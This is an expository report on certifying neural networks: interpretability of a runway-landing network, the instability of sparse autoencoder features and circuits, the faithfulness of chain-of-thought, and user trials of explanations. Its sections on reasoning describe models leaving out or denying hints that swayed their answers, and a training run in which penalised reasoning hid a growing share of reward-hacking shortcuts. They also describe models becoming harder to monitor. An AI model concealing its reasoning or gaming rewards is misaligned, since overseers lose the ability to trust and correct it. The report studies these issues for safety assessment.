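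### A vision-based landing system

Valentin and colleagues applied dictionary learning to their runway network, partly to address EASA's guidance on how a system represents its situation internally. They consider a complete explanation of a deep network unattainable, so they tested a necessary condition for approval. The network should at least represent the runway separately from incidental features of the image and rely mainly on the runway.

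Their network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into 256 patches and ends up with 384 activations for each. A last step turns these activations into keypoints. For each keypoint, it computes a weighted sum of each patch's activations, converts the 256 sums into proportions, and uses them as weights to average the patches' positions. This step has only about 1,500 weights, too few to do much of the computation, so the activations have to contain nearly everything the network has computed.

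The researchers built the dictionary with K-SVD, an older method than the sparse autoencoder. K-SVD minimises ‖Z − DX‖², where Z holds the recorded activations, D the feature directions and X their strengths. Each activation can use at most eight features. The dictionary has 512 features, and its reconstructions account for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The researchers sorted the features by how evenly they activated across the four sources of their images: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. Runways have the same structure in all four, but colours and textures differ. For each feature, they measured the share of patches that activated it in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. A feature with shares of 10, 11, 9 and 10 per cent scores 0.07, while one with shares of 30, 2, 1 and 3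 per cent scores 1.35. They labelled features below the median score as content and those above it as style. In the examples they show, content features respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style features respond to textures and rendering artefacts.

They then estimated how much the last step relies on each feature by multiplying how strongly that step's weights respond to the feature's direction by the feature's average strength. They did this for five training runs each of a network pretrained on other images and a network trained from scratch.

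| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Median keypoint error | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean keypoint error | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Reliance on content | 82% | 80% |

The figure of 82 per cent offers little reassurance, because the much less accurate network scored 80 and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on content therefore can't explain the gap in accuracy.

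The labels are also relative, because a split at the median makes half the features "content" in any network, even one that has learned hardly anything about runways. A feature can also be wrongly labeled as content because it is equally common in all four sources. The researchers give the example of clear skies, which would count as content if every source had them.

The reliance score also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. Suppose a haze feature is equally strong in all 256 patches. It adds the same amount to every sum, which leaves the proportions and the estimated keypoint unchanged, but it still gets a positive reliance score. Removing each feature and measuring how far the keypoints move would test the effect directly, but the researchers leave that to future work.

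### The runtime check

Valentin and colleagues also used the dictionary to build a monitor that rejects an estimate if too few of the expected features are active. It computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ))

where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. The starting value b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so the monitor leans towards rejection and every active feature can only count in favour of the estimate. A penalty on the weights reduced the 512 features to about 34, of which 78 per cent were content features. Choosing at random would have given about 50 per cent.

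The monitor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96. This is the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. A value of 0.96 means the monitor scores a randomly chosen acceptable image above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 96 per cent of the time. The AUROC doesn't measure how many good estimates the monitor would reject or how many bad ones it would let through, because both depend on the cut-off for p.

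The unacceptable images were also artificial. The researchers cropped the same pictures so that all four runway corners were outside the frame, which makes the task impossible. A more worrying failure is when the runway is in view but the network marks the corners of a taxiway. The ordinary test set could supply some real failures, since it includes a minority of very poor estimates that raise the mean error to more than twice the median. It would be useful to know how many of these the monitor catches.

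### Repeating the analysis

Valentin and colleagues also list stability across retraining as something still to check. Total reliance on content was similar in all five runs, but this doesn't show that the same features appeared in each one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. It compares autoencoders trained on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, that differ only in their random starting weights. It pairs up the features of two autoencoders and counts a pair as shared if the angle between their directions is at most about 45 degrees. Two autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two larger ones for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of the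 features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

The language model's computation was the same throughout, so the instability comes from the method. Many of the unmatched features had clear descriptions that accurately predicted when they would be active, so a feature that makes sense to one engineer may be missing from another engineer's dictionary. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of feature activations were more stable than TopK autoencoders.

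Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Hiding these unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than hiding a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and fragments of words.

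The unstable features also covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. Two autoencoders can learn different directions that span the same plane. For example, any point on a plane can be described using either the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) or the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features that recurred across runs and built more stable dictionaries from them, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy.

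An applicant could do the same and submit only claims about features that recur. But recurring features tend to be common ones, while safety often depends on rare events. In a runway network, a feature that doesn't recur might be the one for a vehicle on the runway.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". An engineer might hope to learn which method the network uses.

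Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

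Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. A certifier has more reason to care whether the explanation is unique, because it is supposed to justify trust on untested images. Two explanations can fit all the tested cases and still imply different behaviour elsewhere, as the altimeter models did when an altimeter stuck.

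Real language models show the same thing. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on a standard task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found two subnetworks, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Because the search for the second subnetwork penalised overlap with the first, the result shows that GPT-2 contains two different parts that can do the task, but not that the whole model normally uses both.

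Makou and colleagues argue that such differences can be superficial. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits contained different connections, but those extracted with one set of words worked about equally well on the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also trained small models that used different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. An applicant could use this approach to show that several circuits amount to one mechanism, at least for a narrow task.

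Mahale (2026) is less optimistic in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which considers what would happen if a company filed circuits as evidence under the EU AI Act. The study ran circuit discovery on GPT-2's name task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two of these circuits, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement named the early layers as responsible, and the second most common named the late ones.

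That figure overstates the problem for a careful applicant. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two. An assessor would reject those before comparing circuits. When Mahale compared only the layers credited in circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. But this figure understates the problem, because the largest circuits always agreed, and so did random sets of connections of the same size. At that size a circuit touches every component, so the rule can produce only one statement.

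Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a claim should list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report what share of them lead to the same claim. This seems a sensible requirement for any explanation in a certification file. The study covers one small model and one task, so its percentages may not apply to a runway network.

Even a circuit that passes an intervention test may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks, and that removing one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks as much as on that task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

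### Comparing features with simpler tools

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary captures the concepts a network uses, its features should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using them to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples.

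The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using only the best sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions were missing information that mattered. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these results and several negative results from other groups.

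The features did help expose flaws in the team's data, such as a difference in whether harmful and harmless examples ended with a bracket. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because a probe fitted to good labels is already well suited to classification. Marks thinks dictionaries are more promising for problems where nobody can collect the right labels. For example, an engineer who knows that a classifier relies on gender might remove the gender features without any data labelled by gender. This is a fair objection to the probing result, but Marks accepts that people who hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model have good reason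 to be disappointed.

The comparison also matters for the landing system, whose monitor classifies images by their internal features. The study doesn't report whether a linear probe on the same activations would do as well. If it would, the advantage of the 34 features is that an engineer can see which ones were missing when the monitor rejected an estimate, which would help an investigator but wouldn't make the monitor safer.

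### The state of the field in late 2026

The teams that invested most in complete accounts of a network's computation have changed priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now urgently needs tools for these tasks.

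One success of this narrower kind comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who trained a system that describes a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly. Agents with this tool did better than those without it.

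Other researchers think that the ambitious goal was sound and the dictionaries were a detour. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that architectural faults, rather than superposition, were the main cause of the confusing neurons in early image networks. After retraining one of those networks, InceptionV1, with later architectural improvements, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a modern language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, and short written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages they respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

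If this holds up, two engineers would at least be studying the same units, because a trained network's neurons are fixed. That would remove one of the difficulties and give developers a reason to choose architectures with readable neurons. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and both studies come from the same company. They also leave a gap that matters for certification, because a description can be right about a neuron's strong and typical responses and still miss what the neuron does in a rare situation. Weak activations that hardly affect average loss might matter on a particular approach.

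### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The lack of a unique explanation weakens some claims much less than others. Suppose an engineer finds a feature that responds to a map provider's watermark, removes it from the activations, and sees the estimated runway corner move by five pixels. That movement shows that the network has a fault, whether or not another dictionary would have contained the same feature. The engineer can confirm the fault by adding watermarks to new photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a way to search the components of a vision network by meaning, which should make such faults easier to find.

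Failing to find a watermark feature proves much less. The dictionary may have missed the feature, as each of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders missed features that others found, or merged it with something else. The information could also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. For the landing system, that part is up to 10 per cent of the variance, and nobody has reported how many pixels of keypoint error it accounts for. An engineer could measure this by running the last step on the reconstructed activations and comparing the resulting keypoints with the originals.

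Mechanistic interpretability can therefore reveal specific faults and test necessary conditions, such as whether a network represents runway structure at all. It can't yet explain a network completely enough for an assessor to conclude that the network does nothing else that could cause harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that the safety benefits are largely untested, and recommends using these methods as one layer of protection among several. The most useful next experiment for the landing system is to remove the style features one at a time and record how far each removal shifts the predicted runway position.

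## Judging explanations that a language model writes about itself

The runway network can't describe its own computation, so engineers have to work it out from outside. But anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply. A company that builds a clinical or cockpit assistant on one might hope to submit those replies as explanations.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the result. The model produces explanations in the same way as answers. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining their decisions, so it learns what a good explanation of, for example, a diagnosis looks like. But next-token prediction doesn't include checking the explanation against the computation that produced the diagnosis, so the explanation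 is usually plausible but may not be faithful to that computation.

Suppose a language model reads a patient's chart and writes "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. The doctor asks why, and the model cites a fast heart rate and a recent long flight. This is a post-hoc explanation. The model wrote it after the diagnosis, so it can't have caused the diagnosis. A second model that saw only the chart and the diagnosis could have written it just as well.

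A model writes its reasoning, also called chain of thought, before its answer. The network takes that reasoning as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can be part of the cause, but it may not be, because the network also has the chart as input. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which models had settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning.

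An engineer can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose the model is calculating a dose at 0.1 mg per kilogram for a 70 kg patient. The engineer stops the text after the weight, changes 70 to 50 and lets the model continue. An answer of 5 mg shows that the model uses what it wrote, while 7 mg suggests that it doesn't, although it may have reread the patient's chart and corrected the error. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. The models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

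### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, an engineer asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as "the consultant thinks it's B". If the answer changes from A to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and complete reasoning would mention it. The score is the share of these changed answers where the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Some answers change by chance, because software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers change to the suggested option when a hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, or 25 per cent. If 20 answers change to the same options when the questions are rerun without a hint, about 20 of the 200 changes probably happened by chance. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of those 20, the corrected rate is 50/180, or 28 per cent.

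Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts that either included a user's suggested answer or gave worked examples in which the right option was always A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned either influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the exercise on models trained to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* summarises the result as 1–20 per cent, which is too low to match either average. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have even denied seeing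 a hint that demonstrably affected their answer.

### Measurements from 2026

*Lie to Me* applied the hint test to open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 84.9 per cent of the relevant cases, and the much smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think did so in 56.9 per cent. Rates for 12 such models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* notes that training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

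These rates determine how much a reader can conclude when the model doesn't mention an influence in its reasoning. Suppose a consultant's suspicion decides one answer in ten, and the model never mentions the suspicion when it had no effect. With a mention rate of 85 per cent, there is still a 1.6 per cent chance that the suspicion decided an answer when the model doesn't mention it. With a rate of 25 per cent, the chance is 7.7 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent before reading the reasoning.

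The engineer's findings also depend on which text they examine. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0 per cent of cases and in its final answers in none, by a rough keyword count. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this kind of gap. A doctor who sees only the answer and its short justification would miss what the reasoning contains. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

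The rate at which a model mentions hints varies with the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study, but *Lie to Me* cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which the model mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. An applicant who tested only harmful hints would therefore report a misleadingly high rate.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between related questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether airport X is farther than airport Y and when asked whether Y is farther than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a general bias towards "yes" may have produced both. Models trained to reason were more faithful than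 others, but not perfectly so.

There are good objections to the hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead a model to look harder at the evidence for B and write a real argument that its answer then depends on. Such reasoning is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about what "faithful" means, but an assessor who wants to know whether a consultant's guess can sway the diagnosis still needs the reasoning to mention the guess. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't examine its internal workings.

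Published results for the newest commercial models are incomplete and inconsistent. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, in different ways, while Google DeepMind's safety framework reports don't cover faithfulness systematically. Outsiders can supply some of the missing results, as Mayne and colleagues did by testing 18 frontier models.

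### Penalising what the reasoning contains

Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and models can learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results. A developer might try to improve a model by penalising bad reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

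Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned had risen from about 11 to about 46.

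This was a small run that didn't contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training that leaves the reasoning alone may still make it less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Bakker and Anwar (2026), however, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This made the reasoning more useful for monitoring in all three models where earlier training had made it less useful. But reasoning that only stated the answer would be highly informative about it without explaining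 it, so an assessor would still want a hint test.

### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

The case for relying on written reasoning is strongest for difficult tasks. A network with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps in a row, each depending on the last, before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to use the text to carry intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as a safety opportunity because people can check text the model needs for signs of misbehaviour. They also call it fragile and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

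A hint like "The consultant thinks it's B" is simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. In 2025 Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with hints too complicated to use without written steps. The reasoning then almost always showed the model using them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

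However, a model that needs written steps can still leave out some of what influences its answer. An assistant that compares twelve airports may have to write down its fuel figures, but it doesn't have to write down its tendency to favour the airport where most flights in its training data diverted.

The range of tasks that need written steps is also shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two rough indicators of how hard it will be to monitor a model through its reasoning: how well the model solves problems without written reasoning, and how much it can control what its reasoning contains.

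The first indicator improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Developers work hard to reduce perplexity because lower perplexity makes models better at almost everything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and the first indicator. Some changes in architecture have a similar effect on this indicator.

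Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase the second indicator, a model's control over its reasoning. This weakens an encouraging result from earlier in 2026, when OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little of this control and that training after the initial stage reduced it. Wang and colleagues call both indicators imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

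The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved competition problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Many decisions at a bedside or in a cockpit take an expert much less than 40 minutes. Mathematics problems are a poor guide to how hard those decisions are for a model, but an applicant can no longer assume that the assistant has to write its steps down. The applicant can check by switching the reasoning off and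 seeing whether performance drops.

### Approving a clinical or cockpit assistant

EASA's objective EXP-17 requires an assistant's explanation to be valid for each relevant output. Written reasoning can't establish this by itself, because even the best of the 12 open-weight models failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer. Reasoning can still support an application for certification in more limited ways.

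One use of a model's written reasoning is to expose faults. If the model writes that the captain seems to prefer Shannon and recommends Shannon for that reason, an engineer can delete the captain's remark and rerun the case to see whether the recommendation changes, which would confirm the fault.

The other way to judge an explanation is to check its argument on its merits. Suppose the assistant recommends landing at Shannon because the crosswind is 12 knots, the aircraft's limit is 25 knots and there is enough fuel. Conventional software can compare each figure with the weather report, the aircraft manual and the fuel gauges. If the figures are right, they give the recommendation some support, whatever caused the model to make it. The argument may still omit something important, such as a closed runway, so the software should check a fixed list of required items and reject any recommendation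 that fails one. Engineers can write requirements for such a checker and test it under DO-178C.

A similar list for a drug dose can include the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. An open-ended diagnosis has no complete list, so the assistant's reasons would give much weaker support for it.

An applicant who wants the assistant's reasoning to count as an explanation should run hint tests on the finished assistant, using influences it will meet in service, such as the doctor's first guess, the order of the options, or the airline's usual diversion airport. The applicant should report a separate rate for each influence, measured on the text the user sees, and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. If the supplier trains the model further, the applicant must repeat the tests, because in Google's case the share of unmentioned shortcuts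 more than tripled within a single training run.

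## Testing explanations on the people who will use them

An assistant's reasoning can pass every hint test and still leave a pilot worse off. The pilot might skip the explanation, misread it, or trust the recommendation simply because it comes with one. Engineers have to test for this by giving the explanation to the people who will use it and measuring what they do, because running the model alone doesn't show how people will respond.

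Researchers look at three outcomes. Understanding is whether someone can predict the model's output, such as the score it will give a new loan applicant. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, whether the person follows the model's advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI's correct answers.

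*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations make people feel they understand a system better but have no clear effect on trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that findings on trust are ambiguous partly because researchers often fail to separate trust from reliance.

### What good reliance is worth

Suppose a clinician working alone gets 73 per cent of diagnoses right, and an AI gets 80 of 100 right. Assume for now that the clinician is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The table shows how many diagnoses are right, on average, if the clinician follows the AI to different degrees and otherwise relies on their own judgement.

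| Clinician follows the AI | Right, of the AI's 80 correct cases | Right, of the AI's 20 wrong cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.4 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| In half of all cases | 69.2 | 7.3 | 76.5 |
| In 80 per cent of all cases | 75.7 | 2.9 | 78.6 |
| Always | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
| Only when it is right | 80.0 | 14.6 | 94.6 |

If the clinician follows a share a of the AI's right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, the number of correct diagnoses is 73 + 21.6·a − 14.6·b. An ideal explanation would raise a and lower b, but one that only makes the AI more persuasive raises both. If the clinician follows the AI in 80 per cent of all cases instead of half, the total rises by 2.1. A trial that counted only correct diagnoses would therefore report a benefit, even though the clinician catches 2.9 of the AI's mistakes instead of 7.3. With an AI that was right in only 60 cases, the same change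 would lower the total from 66.5 to 62.6.

The figure of 94.6 is optimistic because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If the clinician could get only five of the AI's 20 wrong cases right, the best possible total would be 85.

### Designing a trial

A sound trial randomly assigns people to work without AI, with the AI's answer alone, or with the answer and an explanation. Only the comparison between the two AI groups measures what the explanation adds. Researchers can measure over-reliance only if the AI is deliberately wrong in some cases for both of these groups. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its trial used only cases where the advice was correct. In such a trial, an explanation that made people follow the AI blindly would appear highly effective.

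The results of these tests also depend on how accurate the AI is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies mostly used an AI that was much better than the participants. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with help, but the AI scored 87.0 per cent by itself. The explanations seemed to help, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate. An applicant for certification can't choose how good the AI is, so the applicant should report separately how people performed when the AI was wrong.

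*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. This is good advice, though asking people to commit to a decision first may change how they behave.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues published a trial with a deliberately biased AI in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist describes the design. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, six with it, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the participants, 226 were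 randomly assigned to also see the AI's explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-ray. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that the AI was systematically biased in three of the cases.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | AI alone | AI with heat map |
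|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice, but most didn't, and the 2.2-point difference between the two biased conditions was not statistically significant. An explanation can therefore reveal a model's fault without protecting the patient. The trial was a web survey in which each clinician saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. But a clinician on a ward may also see biased outputs only occasionally.

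Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found instead that more experienced clinicians followed the AI more often, but it had only ten participants.

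Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. The explanation highlighted the words that, according to LIME, most influenced the AI.

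That flat total combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help when the answer was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made people less accurate when the answer was wrong. On the book reviews it had the opposite effect, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the rival answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful answers, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

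### Readable models and the people who use them

An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but people may still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and nearly all the model's predictions were the same across conditions.

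People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box rated theirs. But neither the better understanding nor the extra confidence led them to follow the model's predictions more closely.

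One test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients, and therefore the cause of the error, stayed closer to the bad price than people given a black-box model. The researchers suspected information overload, and the difference essentially disappeared when they added a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms. In another experiment, people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

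These results don't weaken the case for giving readable models to reviewers. A reviewer who has a week to study the coefficients can ask what the model predicts when an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. A warning that the input is unusual may be more useful than a readable model to someone who has only a minute per apartment. EASA expects a monitor of the operational design domain to provide something close to this warning.

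### When an explanation does help people catch mistakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. In five studies, they asked a total of 731 participants to find the right exit from a maze with four exits, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

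The line didn't measurably reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a line is much easier than solving a big maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried that version. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that trials such as Bansal's found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

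This is a convincing account, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Users can check the line against the walls, whatever the AI computed, so it works as a proof of the answer. A heat map on an X-ray proves nothing about the patient, so even a clinician who notices the highlighted bones must still make the diagnosis unaided. The blue line is also of limited use because software that can detect a crossed wall could simply reject the answer.

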